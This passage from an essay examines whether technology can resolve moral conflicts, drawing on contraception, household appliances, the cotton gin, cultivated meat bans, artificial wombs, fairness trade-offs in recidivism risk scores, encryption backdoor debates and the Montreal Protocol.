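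Greenwood and Guner then show how such private decisions could change a society's customs. In their model, people differ in how much they want sex and tend to mix with others who share their views. As contraception becomes cheaper, more people join the groups that accept premarital sex. Custom in the model is the sum of these choices, so it changes without anyone being persuaded by a moral argument. The model reproduces the rise in premarital sex well, which shows that cheaper contraception could have caused it but doesn't rule out other causes from the same century, such as the growth of cities and the decline of religion.

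*From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2010) treats the taboo on sex as largely a way for parents to prevent harm. On this account, teaching children to be ashamed of sex takes time and effort, and parents do it as long as the harm it prevents is worth the trouble. Better contraception reduced that harm, so parents taught less shame and the stigma faded.

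Better contraception made sex safer but did not reduce births outside marriage. If 6 of 100 unmarried women have sex without contraception, at a yearly pregnancy risk of 85%, about 5 will become pregnant in a year. If 75 have sex and all use reliable contraception, about 4 will. But if 15 of those 75 use none, the total is about 16. *The Wife's Protector* (Greenwood, Guner and Kopecky, 2020) links better contraception to more births outside marriage and to a decline in marriage. Danaher and Sætra cite an argument by the economist Marina Adshade that these births had the unplanned effect of weakening the stigma of having a child outside marriage.

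Wider access to contraception and abortion could leave women who wanted neither worse off. George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz argued in 1996 that a woman could once insist that a man promise to marry her if she became pregnant, but that this promise became harder to get when other women stopped needing it. Contraception made it easier for most couples to have both intimacy and security, but it also shifted power away from some women who kept to the old rules.

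### The pill, abortion and women's careers

The pill may also have eased a conflict between love and work. A woman who started a medical degree in the 1960s faced years of training, during which she could stay celibate, risk a pregnancy that would end her studies, or marry and probably have children early. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued in *The Power of the Pill* (2002) that the pill removed the need for this choice. It reduced the risk of pregnancy, and it also let other people marry later, so a woman who waited until she had qualified would still find plenty of single men.

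To test this, Goldin and Katz used differences between state laws. The US government approved the pill in 1960, but in many states an unmarried woman under 21 could not get it without her parents' consent. States changed these rules at different times, mostly in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so a woman's access at a given age depended on her state and birth year. They compared women across states and birth years to separate the effect of the pill from national trends such as feminism. They found that early access was associated with later marriage among college graduates and with more women entering professions such as law and medicine.

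Caitlin Myers disputes much of this. In a 2012 draft, *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, she objected that researchers had classified the state laws inconsistently and paid too little attention to abortion, which young women gained the right to obtain confidentially at around the same time as the pill. If a state made both available within a year or two, a study that measures only the pill will attribute the effects of both to the pill. Myers built a new record of the laws and estimated the two effects separately. In *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), she concluded that the pill did encourage the sexual revolution, but that abortion was what allowed large numbers of women to delay marriage and motherhood.

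Myers's finding weakens Goldin and Katz's account without refuting all of it. Deneault's *Power of the Pill?* (2024) notes that researchers had thought the pill helped women's education and careers probably because it let them delay marriage and children, the link Myers questions. *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, describes another possible link, in which a girl who knows she will be able to control when she has children plans a longer education, even if she would not have become pregnant without contraception.

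If Myers is right, the pill did less to resolve the conflict than it first seemed, because many women avoided having to choose between a career and early motherhood by using abortion, which millions of people consider wrong. That choice became easier for these women, but their conflict with opponents of abortion became more important. Neither study credits technology alone. The pill was on sale for years before legislators and judges let young single women have it.

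### Washing machines and rising standards

In *Engines of Liberation*, Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu (2005) argue that household appliances saved women time and so freed them to take paid jobs. They describe a test from the 1940s in which American farm women took about four hours to wash a load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with an electric machine. In their model, better household technology accounts for more than half of the twentieth century's rise in married women's employment. Danaher and Sætra add that people then began to think that a woman without a job was not doing her share.

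The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan had already given a less optimistic account of household machines in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Machines made each task easier, but they also changed who did it and how often. Families had once paid servants or sent washing to commercial laundries, and husbands and children had chopped wood and beaten rugs. After gas stoves, vacuum cleaners and washing machines arrived, most of the husband's work disappeared and most of the rest fell to the wife. People also began to expect clean clothes every day. In surveys that Joann Vanek compared in 1974, full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, which supports Cowan's account.

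The farm test figures show how both accounts can be true. If a family that used to wash one load a week by hand now washes six by machine, the work still takes about four hours. The family has much cleaner clothes, but the woman who washes them has no more free time. Cowan still saw a benefit, arguing that a housewife in 1950 could give her family on her own a standard of health and comfort that had required three or four servants a century earlier.

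Later estimates fall between the two accounts. The economist Valerie Ramey (2009) calculated that women of working age did about six hours a week less housework in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve hours less by 2005. Men did thirteen hours a week more over the whole period. Most of the fall in women's housework therefore came after the main appliances were common, when women were taking jobs and men were doing more at home. The machines made it possible to have both a clean home and a career, but families still had to agree on how clean the home should be and who would do the work.

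### The cotton gin and the end of slavery

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, the best-known machine in the history of American slavery, strengthened slavery by increasing the demand for enslaved labour. This counts against the suggestion, sometimes made by people who are optimistic about technology, that machines ended slavery by making it unnecessary. The gin pulled the seeds out of short-fibred cotton. One person could clean only about a pound a day by hand, but about fifty with a small gin.

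The cotton gin, invented in 1793, increased the demand for enslaved workers in the United States, although it saved labour. People still had to plant and pick the cotton by hand, and cheaper cleaning made growing it very profitable. Planters spread across the Deep South and bought people to work the new land. Slave traders and owners forced about a million people to move there from the older slave states. The country's enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

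Historians disagree about how much economic change helped to end slavery. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery once the Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline and industry no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave trade was still growing and profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807, so campaigners and voters must have acted against the country's economic interest. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman made a strong case in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that American slavery was profitable up to the Civil War, although other historians attacked much of the rest of the book.

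The philosopher Nigel Pleasants takes a position between them. He argues that people had always been able to see that slaves suffered, but few condemned the whole institution until paid labour offered a workable alternative. On this view, a new option made the moral argument possible, but people still had to win it. That fits the evidence better than the idea that machines made slavery obsolete. Manufacturers did not sell mechanical cotton pickers in large numbers until the 1940s, so if Americans had waited for a machine to replace field hands, slavery might have lasted another eighty years.

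Britain ended slavery in its colonies through a compromise. In an 1833 act, Parliament freed the slaves, paid their owners £20 million and made most of the freed people keep working for those owners for several years. Ending slavery in the United States took a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, followed by a constitutional amendment.

### Cultivated meat

Many people enjoy meat but dislike what happens to the animals. Companies hope to remove that conflict with cultivated meat, which they make by feeding nutrients to animal cells in a tank until the cells form muscle and fat. Upside Foods, a Californian company, promotes its product as real chicken without the ethical, environmental and health problems of slaughter. If cultivated meat tasted the same as conventional meat and cost no more, people who love meat and people who want to protect animals could both have what they want without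 converting each other.

Cultivated meat has become much cheaper to make. Mark Post, a Dutch scientist, served the first cultivated burger in 2013, which cost €250,000 to make. His company, Mosa Meat, announced in December 2025 that it had cut costs by a factor of 100,000. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, calculates that this is about €8 a pound. Friedrich is a leading advocate of the industry, and his figures come from its companies. He reports that Wildtype, a salmon producer, now spends less than $10 a pound on ingredients, but that its fish remains expensive because the company produces so little. Cheap cultivated meat will require large factories, which few investors currently want to fund.

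Cultivated meat companies raised over $2.5 billion between 2021 and 2023, according to Flynn (2026) in *Sunday Edition*. In 2025 they raised only $73.9 million, according to the *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) by the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. The report counts more than 140 companies, seven of which have permission to sell their products somewhere. Customers can legally buy cultivated meat in Singapore, Australia and most of the United States, but sales are tiny. No American shop stocked it until 2025. CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026) states that by April 2026 nobody was producing any for sale in the country.

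Italy banned cultivated meat in late 2023, and French legislators introduced a similar bill (Fortune, 2024). Florida followed in May 2024, when Governor Ron DeSantis said he was fighting "the global elite's plan to force the world to eat meat" from a petri dish. Selling it there is a crime, and a restaurant that does so can lose its permit and be fined up to $5,000 per violation. Alabama, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska have also passed bans, and Indiana and Texas have two-year moratoriums. In March 2026, South Dakota became the eighth state to ban or suspend sales. Its governor vetoed a bill that amounted to a permanent ban and signed a five-year ban instead.

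Other states have chosen a milder remedy. RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States* counts 23 with labelling rules for alternative proteins. One is Arizona, where a June 2026 law requires packages to state that the meat came from cultivated cells (Giddens, 2026, *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'*). A label is a better compromise than a ban for people who only want to know what they are eating, but it doesn't help a rancher who fears losing customers.

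Upside sued Florida but has so far failed to stop the ban. In March, Judge Brasher (2026) ruled in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* that federal poultry law probably does not override the ban. He noted that the Florida politicians who promoted it had called the product experimental and mentioned the threat to the state's farmers. Upside replies that the state never claimed the company's chicken was less safe, according to DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026). The appeal did not cover the company's separate claim that Florida is unlawfully protecting its own farmers from out-of-state competition.

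Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy if they tried* reports that the main American beef producers' association is not worried about the competition and that some of its representatives oppose the bans. Republican legislators in Wyoming voted down a proposed ban because they did not think the government should decide what people eat.

The inventors were trying to resolve a conflict between eating meat and sparing animals, but they created another, because many ranchers see raising cattle as a way of life as well as a source of food. A perfect substitute for beef would take away the customers who sustain that way of life. Ranchers also have reason to fear that a substitute will make beef easier to ban. Opponents of embryo research hope iPS cells will have the same effect on that research, and they called for a ban after the cells had succeeded. Defenders of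 conventional meat have already banned the substitute, before it could succeed.

The bans also delay the fix itself. Friedrich thinks that the bans, slow regulators and the lack of approval in the European Union have all helped to put off investors. Without investment, companies can't build large factories, and the price stays high. Some consumers also have doubts, and FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) lists safety, trust and whether the product is halal among the unsettled questions. Cultivated meat could be on sale in the United Kingdom in 2027, according to *Another US state bans cultivated meat* by the campaign group Species Unite. Sales there would be a better test of whether people want it when they can buy it.

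### When values change to fit the technology

Suppose that cultivated meat becomes cheap and that, fifty years later, nearly everyone thinks killing animals for food is wrong. Giving up slaughter would by then require little sacrifice, so people would be more willing to condemn it. Whether this would count as solving today's conflict depends on whose values one uses to judge. Most people alive at the time would say the conflict had been solved, while a rancher from 2026 would say that his side had lost.

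Whether a change in morals resolves a conflict depends partly on what the older value was for. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* gives the example of a host in the 1960s who offered guests cigarettes because it was the caring thing to do. A host today shows care by not offering them. The 1960s host could have accepted this change on learning what smoking does to the lungs, because it served a value the host already had. Much of the change over contraception was similar. Some parents condemned premarital sex because a pregnancy could ruin their daughter's life, and contraception gave them the protection they wanted. It did not answer the objection of people who believed that God forbids premarital sex, and for them the conflict ended only in that they were outnumbered.

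A technology can lead people to raise their standards rather than relax them. Washing machines made cleanliness easier, but people then demanded more of it, which brought back some of the old conflict. This contrasts with Sven Ove Hansson's warning that people who alter their moral code to escape dilemmas always make it less demanding.

The cotton gin is the clearest reason not to judge by the later values alone. Many slaveholders of the founding generation called slavery a necessary evil and felt some conflict between their principles and their income. By 1837, with cotton booming, Senator John C. Calhoun was calling it "a positive good". Planters who agreed with him had escaped the conflict by changing their values to suit the gin and the money it made. If the only test were whether people still felt torn, this would count as a success, and so would anything a government or an AI system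 did if it could change people's preferences directly. But the enslaved had no say in the new values and suffered all the harm that came from them.

Judging only by the earlier values is no better, since many people in 1900 would have rejected changes that few women today would want to reverse. A fairer test is whether the people who lose something by a change could accept it for reasons they understand, without anyone shaping their values to make them accept it. The end of the guest's cigarette passes this test, but the planters' change of heart fails it. Contraception passes for most people and fails for some. Too few ranchers and customers have accepted cultivated meat to tell whether it passes.

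## Conflicts that remain when the technology works

An invention can do everything its makers promised and still leave people in conflict. Sometimes the makers misunderstood what people wanted, as would probably happen if people tried to settle the dispute over abortion with artificial wombs. In other cases the values contradict each other, so no invention could satisfy both, as with the risk scores that some American courts use.

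### The hope for artificial wombs

Defenders of abortion usually appeal to a woman's right to control her own body, and opponents appeal to the life of the fetus. The two clash because a woman cannot end an early pregnancy without the fetus dying. *Ectogenesis*, the growth of an embryo or fetus outside the body, could allow the fetus to survive. Peter Singer and Deane Wells raised this hope in *The Reproduction Revolution* (1984). Räsänen's *Ectogenesis, Abortion and a Right to the Death of the Fetus* quotes their view that a woman's freedom over her body does not include "freedom to insist on the death of a being" that could live outside it.

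In *Reproductive ectogenesis* (2004), Stellan Welin imagines a third era of human reproduction, after natural conception and in vitro fertilisation, in which the woman and the fetus never share a body. He argues that when people's legitimate interests conflict and a technology would let everyone satisfy theirs, people must use it. Ruth Marcus's duty to avoid moral conflicts gives people a reason to look for such a technology, whereas Welin's principle requires them to use one that already exists. Under this principle, if a pregnant woman's only legitimate interest is to stop being pregnant, she would have to choose the artificial womb over an abortion. People therefore have to decide which interests are legitimate before they can apply the principle, and it does not protect any interest they leave out.

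William Simkulet (2020) presents ectogenesis as a moral compromise. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a fetus is a person, how far a woman's rights extend, and whether killing is worse than letting die. Under his proposal, women could end their pregnancies and the fetuses would be moved to artificial wombs, without anyone having to settle these questions. He thinks opponents of abortion have a duty to develop and provide the technology, which is fairer than asking everyone to pay for a work-around that only one side wants.

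### What the devices can do

The best-known results come from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and are reported in *An extra-uterine system to physiologically support the extreme premature lamb* (Partridge, Davey and colleagues, 2017). The researchers put fetal lambs in sealed bags of artificial amniotic fluid and connected each umbilical cord to an oxygenator, which adds oxygen to the blood and removes carbon dioxide. Each lamb's heart pumped blood through the oxygenator, without the mechanical pumps that had contributed to heart failure in earlier devices. Eight lambs lived in the final version for 20 to 28 days. The youngest started with lungs about as mature as those of a human fetus at 23 or 24 weeks. The lambs grew wool and opened their eyes, and the researchers stopped the longest experiments at 28 days only because their animal research rules required it.

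Lambs at that stage weigh much more than human fetuses. When the team tried lambs the size of human fetuses, which were far less developed, too much blood flowed through the circuit and the animals swelled with fluid, so those experiments lasted only five to eight days. A lamb's brain also matures faster than a human one. Peers de Nieuwburgh, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of extremely premature lambs supported by the Extrauterine Environment*, therefore used younger lambs, whose brains more closely match those of babies born at 23 to 25 weeks.

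In July 2026, a Barcelona team announced that it could regularly keep fetal sheep alive in an artificial placenta for 14 days, and for 21 at most, according to Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026). One of its sheep, Gaia, had lived for more than a year and developed normally. The project's leader, Eduard Gratacós, compared the device to an early aeroplane that can fly but is not yet safe for passengers. In September, the team expected a first human test in two or three years, according to Onda Cero's *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos* (2026). El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno para neonatos* (2026) reports that by November the team's company was finishing preparations for a trial.

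Matt Kemp, who leads an Australian project, is far less optimistic and thinks clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away (Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026)). One reason for caution is that a placenta also supplies hormones and growth signals, which no device can yet replace. In one experiment, fetal sheep survived for up to 14 days but grew less than they should have (Abdulraheem's *Artificial Placenta and Partial Ectogenesis for Extremely Preterm Infants* (2026)). Most of the evidence still comes from sheep. Regulators have been preparing for human studies since at least September 2023, when the US regulator, the FDA (2023), asked its advisers how researchers should design them.

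These teams want to help babies born too early. Partridge and colleagues write that they do not aim to save fetuses younger than those hospitals can already keep alive. Other researchers doubt that an artificial placenta could support a fetus much below 20 weeks, partly because connecting the device to the fetus's blood vessels might harm its heart. More than nine in ten abortions in the United States take place in the first 13 weeks, so the machine Singer and Wells had in mind would have to work months earlier in pregnancy than any device now in development.

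Existing artificial womb designs could still remove a different conflict. If a woman develops dangerously high blood pressure at 23 weeks, delivering the baby protects her, but the baby may die or suffer lasting harm. She, her partner and her doctors all want both of them to live, and a reliable artificial womb would make that possible.

### What women want from an abortion

Singer and Wells assumed that a woman who seeks an abortion wants only to stop being pregnant. Leslie Cannold interviewed women about this in the 1990s, and many disagreed. Segers (2021), in *The path toward ectogenesis*, reports that women on both sides of the abortion debate disliked the idea of moving a fetus to an artificial womb and giving the child up for adoption. Women who opposed abortion thought a good mother should take care of her child herself. Many who supported it said they would go on feeling responsible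 for a child living somewhere else, whereas an abortion would prevent them from becoming mothers. Cannold's interviews show that some women on each side wanted something an artificial womb would not provide, but her sample was too small and unrepresentative to show how many women think this way.

Räsänen argues that this wish can amount to a right. He thinks that if both genetic parents want the death of a fetus that could live outside the woman's body, they have a right to it together, but that the woman alone does not. His main reason is that becoming a parent against one's will is a harm. Even if the law frees the genetic parents of every duty, other people may still treat them as the child's real parents, and they may see themselves that way.

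Eric Mathison and Jeremy Davis had objected that sperm donors, surrogates and parents who place a child for adoption can suffer the same harm, and that nobody thinks this harm gives them such a right. Räsänen replies that several philosophers do think genetic parents have duties they cannot hand over. He challenges his opponents to produce a theory of parenthood on which such people owe the child nothing.

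In *Willing Mothers*, Kennedy defends a theory that could meet this challenge. She argues that people acquire a parent's rights and duties only by choosing to take them on. On this view, genetic parents who refuse would owe the child nothing, and the duties of a parent would fall to the people who adopt it. But even if the theory is sound, relatives could still ask about the child, and the genetic parents could still wonder how it was. Segers notes that critics doubt such distress is serious enough to justify a right to the fetus's death.

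Räsänen also appeals to genetic privacy. He says that a scientist who stole his DNA and grew a clone of him in an artificial womb would violate his rights. Mathison and Davis point out that a fetus has only half of each parent's genes. Räsänen answers that the parents together supply all of the fetus's genes, so they hold the right jointly, like two people who own a company. The clone example supports his argument less than it seems to, because the scientist stole the DNA. As Segers observes, a right to genetic privacy most plausibly protects people from misuse of their genes, and it is unclear why adoption would count as misuse.

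His last argument is that the parents own the fetus. Couples are allowed to have their spare frozen embryos destroyed, and he sees no moral difference between an embryo in a freezer and one in a womb. Mathison and Davis agree that the location makes no difference, but they conclude that destroying frozen embryos is wrong too. They add that owning something does not always include the right to destroy it. For example, the owner of a historic building is not allowed to demolish it.

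Räsänen accepts that children are not property, because they are persons. He also accepts that his conclusion might change if an early fetus were a person, as many opponents of abortion believe it is. Ectogenesis was supposed to let the two sides coexist without settling whether a fetus is a person. If people want abortions partly to avoid having a child in the world, the conflict again depends on that question.

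Other people may gladly raise some of the children born through ectogenesis, which would spare their genetic parents some worry. But if most women seeking abortions chose ectogenesis, or had to use it, the United States would need many more adoptive families, or institutions to replace them. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, estimates that more than a million abortions took place in the country in 2024, while Americans adopt only tens of thousands of infants a year through private agencies and lawyers.

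### The burden of moving the fetus

Even a woman who only wants to end her pregnancy may prefer an abortion. In the lamb experiments, surgeons cut open the ewe's womb to reach the fetus. Segers expects the operation on a woman to be at least as risky as a caesarean section, with dangers including heavy bleeding, blood clots and infection. The operation could be riskier early in pregnancy, because the womb has stretched less and the scar may be relatively larger, which could make the womb more likely to tear in a later pregnancy. By contrast, a woman who is eight weeks pregnant can usually end the pregnancy with pills.

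If the law required the woman to have the operation instead, it would restrict her control over her body to save the fetus, so the original conflict would remain. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen has suggested that a woman's claim to refuse the transfer is stronger the more invasive it is. A safer and simpler method would therefore weaken this objection but not remove it, because many people think a competent adult may refuse even minor treatment.

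Artificial wombs could also change abortion law before they could help many women. Some countries allow abortion only until the fetus is *viable*, or able to survive outside the womb. If courts count survival in a machine, the limit will move earlier as the machines improve, even for women who have no access to one. In *Regulating abortion after ectogestation*, Räsänen asks whether the law should ban, allow or require artificial wombs as an alternative to abortion. Allowing them would give women who want the fetus to live another option without taking one from anybody else. If the law required them, opponents of abortion would gain at the expense of women who would have chosen otherwise, much as the success of iPS cells strengthened the case for ending research on embryonic stem cells.

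### Two kinds of fairness in a risk score

Better engineering might make artificial wombs safer and more useful earlier in pregnancy, but it cannot resolve a conflict over the scores that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. People have two goals for those scores that contradict each other, so no score can meet both.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined one such score, COMPAS, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants whom the police did not rearrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company that sold the score replied that a given rating meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Each side used a reasonable definition of fairness and had figures to support its position.

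Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why a score usually cannot be fair in both ways. Suppose a tool flags some people in two groups of 1,000 as likely to be rearrested. The share who are rearrested, called the *base rate*, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, 80% of the people the tool flags are rearrested (its *precision*), and it fails to flag 20% of those who are rearrested (its *miss rate*).

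| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who are rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the tool | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 100 | 40 |
| Everyone who is not rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people flagged among those who are not rearrested. A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B, although a flag means exactly the same thing in both groups. Chouldechova's formula gives the same result for any base rate *p*:

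False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

With the precision and miss rate in the example, the last two terms multiply to 0.2 for both groups, while the first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The false positive rates can match only if the base rates match or the product of the last two terms is zero. If the tool catches anyone at all, that product is zero only when precision is 100%, which means the tool never flags a harmless person.

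Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a stricter result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), for scores that give each person a probability. They wanted three things:

- Among people with a score of 30%, for example, 30% of each group should be rearrested.
- People who are rearrested should have the same average score, *y*, in both groups.
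- People who are not rearrested should also have the same average score, *x*, in both groups.

The first condition means that a group's average score equals its base rate, so *p*·*y* + (1 − *p*)·*x* = *p*. Rearranging gives *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). If *p* differs between the groups, *x* and *y* can be the same for both only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. That requires perfect prediction, with a score of 100% for everyone who will be rearrested and 0% for everyone else.

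Designers can choose which kind of fairness to give up. If they require a false positive rate and a miss rate of 20% in both groups, the tool will flag 320 people in group B, and only half of them will be rearrested. A judge would then have to remember that a flag means an 80% chance of rearrest in one group and a 50% chance in the other. Which kind of fairness matters more is a question of values, so people need to settle it by judgement or compromise.

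Better prediction makes the problem smaller. With a precision of 95% and a miss rate of 5%, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%, a gap of less than 4 percentage points instead of 15. Perfect prediction would eliminate the gap, but nobody can achieve it, because whether someone is rearrested depends on things that have not happened yet, such as whether they find a job or happen to meet a police officer.

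Equal base rates would require social change. Governments might reduce the poverty that leads some people into crime. They might also change how they police, since a rearrest depends on what the police do as well as what the person does, and officers make more arrests where they patrol more. Data scientists can measure differences in base rates, but legislators and police chiefs have far more power to change them.

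Courts can also make a false positive less harmful. If a defendant flagged as likely to miss a court date gets a text message reminder instead of a night in jail, the theorem still holds, but few people will care much about an unequal false positive rate. Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) found that text messages reduced missed court dates in New York by about a fifth.

### Messages that only the police can open

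Many messaging apps use *end-to-end encryption*, which scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. Even the company that runs the app can't. This protects people from criminals and spies, but it also stops the police from reading a suspect's messages, even with a warrant. Governments have therefore asked companies for encryption that the police, but no other outsider, can open.

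If users want nobody but the recipient to read their messages, police access contradicts that by definition. If they only want protection from criminals and hostile states, police access is logically compatible with that, and the obstacle is technical.

Fifteen computer scientists, including two inventors of modern cryptography, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, explained the obstacle to giving police access to encrypted messages in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). A key that opens messages for the police will also open them for anyone who steals it, because software cannot check whether the person using it has a valid warrant. A store of such keys would be among the world's most valuable targets for hackers. Many apps now delete each key soon after use so that a thief cannot read old messages, and police access would usually mean abandoning or weakening this protection. An app with users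 in a hundred countries would also have to decide which governments to give access.

Experience supports them. In 1994 Matt Blaze found a way for users to defeat the police-access feature of the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government was promoting. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies and reached systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The country's cybersecurity agency then advised people at particular risk to use end-to-end encrypted apps. The case against police access rests on engineering judgement rather than a proof like the one about risk scores, so a new invention could in theory overturn it. But cryptographers have examined such proposals for more than thirty years without finding one they consider safe.

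Governments reply that no system is perfectly secure and that a small added risk may be worth taking to catch terrorists and child abusers. In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed that companies secretly add a police officer to a suspect's chat, which would leave the encryption intact. Critics answered that users could then never trust an app to tell them who was in a conversation. A hacker or corrupt employee who gained control of the technique could use it just as effectively.

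Another proposal is to scan messages on the user's phone before the app encrypts them. Here too, most of the flagged photos can be innocent because illegal ones are so rare. Suppose people send a billion photos a day, of which 1,000 are illegal, and a scanner finds 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 900 illegal photos and about a million innocent ones. Scanners that look only for copies of known illegal images wrongly flag far fewer photos, but they miss new images of abuse. Whoever controls the list of forbidden images could also add other material, such as political images.

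The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that would have let authorities order companies to scan even encrypted messages for child sexual abuse. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025, the governments of the member states agreed on a version that would let companies continue scanning but not require it. Parliament and the governments took these positions into negotiations in 2026. The Commission also planned a "technology roadmap" for 2026 to look for ways to give the police access without weakening security, which cryptographers say nobody can do.

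Britain has tried to use existing powers. In early 2025, the press reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to its customers' encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup protection in Britain rather than build a way in. In August, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the press reported a new order, limited to British users. At the start of 2026, the protection was still unavailable to new users in Britain. The Online Safety Act of 2023 also lets the regulator require companies to use approved scanning technology, though ministers told Parliament that it would do so only when this was technically feasible.

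Police can already get into some suspects' phones by exploiting flaws in the software. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and read messages from thousands of users. Exploiting flaws is closer to a compromise than a fix, because the police get some messages but not all, and most people keep their encryption. However, investigators who rely on a flaw have a reason not to report it, and an unreported flaw leaves everyone else who uses the software at risk.

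### How to tell whether a conflict will remain

Suppose a pianist practises at night and keeps a neighbour awake. A digital piano with headphones seems to solve the problem, and three steps can help the pianist and the neighbour check whether it would work before anyone buys one.

1. Describe the finished device to the people on each side, assume that it works perfectly, and ask what they would still object to. If the pianist plays mainly for the pleasure of filling the room with sound, headphones will not help. Cannold's interviews were a test of this sort, and they cost far less than an artificial womb.
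2. Write down exactly what each side would accept, and check whether both descriptions could be true at once. Silence next door and music in the pianist's ears can go together. Equal precision and equal error rates cannot, given unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, and nor can two pianists both be the best in town.
3. If the descriptions clash, find the facts that make them clash, and ask who could change them and how soon. If the walls are thin, a builder can help. If the base rates differ because of poverty or policing, the people to ask are voters and legislators, and defendants will need a fair rule in the meantime.

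People's answers about which solutions they would accept can change. Someone who would accept an artificial womb in theory may refuse after learning about the surgery, and a government may accept less access to messages after its own officials' phones have been hacked. It makes sense to ask again when people can try a prototype.

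## Using compromise and technology together

People whose values conflict can compromise for now and also pay someone to look for a better option. How much they should spend on the search depends on how much they give up in the compromise and how likely the search is to succeed.

### How much a search is worth

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Two groups have a compromise that leaves them with a combined loss of L a year. They can also spend k a year on research, which succeeds at a steady rate of h a year. Once it succeeds, the spending stops and the yearly loss falls to a share s of L. People care less about a loss the further off it is, so the model discounts future losses at a rate of r a year.

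On these assumptions, losing L every year for ever is as bad as losing L/r today. Success saves (1 − s)L a year, which is worth (1 − s)L/r. Each year of research buys a chance h of winning that prize, so research pays if

k < (1 − s)Lh/r

Suppose L = 100, h = 0.1 and r = 0.05. A complete fix (s = 0) is worth 2,000, so the groups gain from spending up to 200 a year to find it, which is twice their yearly loss under the compromise. If the invention would remove only half of the loss (s = 0.5), the limit falls to 100 a year.

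At this rate the research takes ten years on average, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that it takes longer. If the groups would lose 160 a year by fighting, a compromise saves them 60 a year until the research succeeds. That saving is worth 60/(r + h), or 400, today, compared with 1,200 for a compromise that lasted forever. The groups should still settle, but they have less reason to spend years perfecting terms that an invention may soon make obsolete.

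A tolerable compromise also reduces the incentive to look for something better, because research is worth the most to the groups, up to 320 a year, while they are fighting. Too much hope for an invention can do harm as well. If the true success rate is 0.02 a year, the average wait is 50 years, and people who refuse to settle until the invention arrives will keep suffering the harm of the conflict.

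Sometimes nobody will do enough research without an agreement. If ten countries share the loss of 100 equally, a country acting alone gains from spending up to 20 a year, but together they would gain from spending up to 200.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) began as a technological fix. From 1928 they replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Keeping cooling cheap and safe now conflicted with preventing these diseases.

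Spray cans were easy to change because pumps could replace the gas, and the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Refrigerators and air conditioners needed new chemicals. Chemists knew that the best candidates were molecules much like CFCs but with less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which factories already made on a large scale. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Compounds of this type had appeared in patents since the 1930s.

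Manufacturers nevertheless stopped working on substitutes around 1981, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023). They expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of further regulation. In September 1986, DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, wrote that it had identified alternatives for some uses by 1980, but that neither the market nor regulators had given it a reason to sell them. It thought companies could introduce them in volume in about five years with the right incentives.

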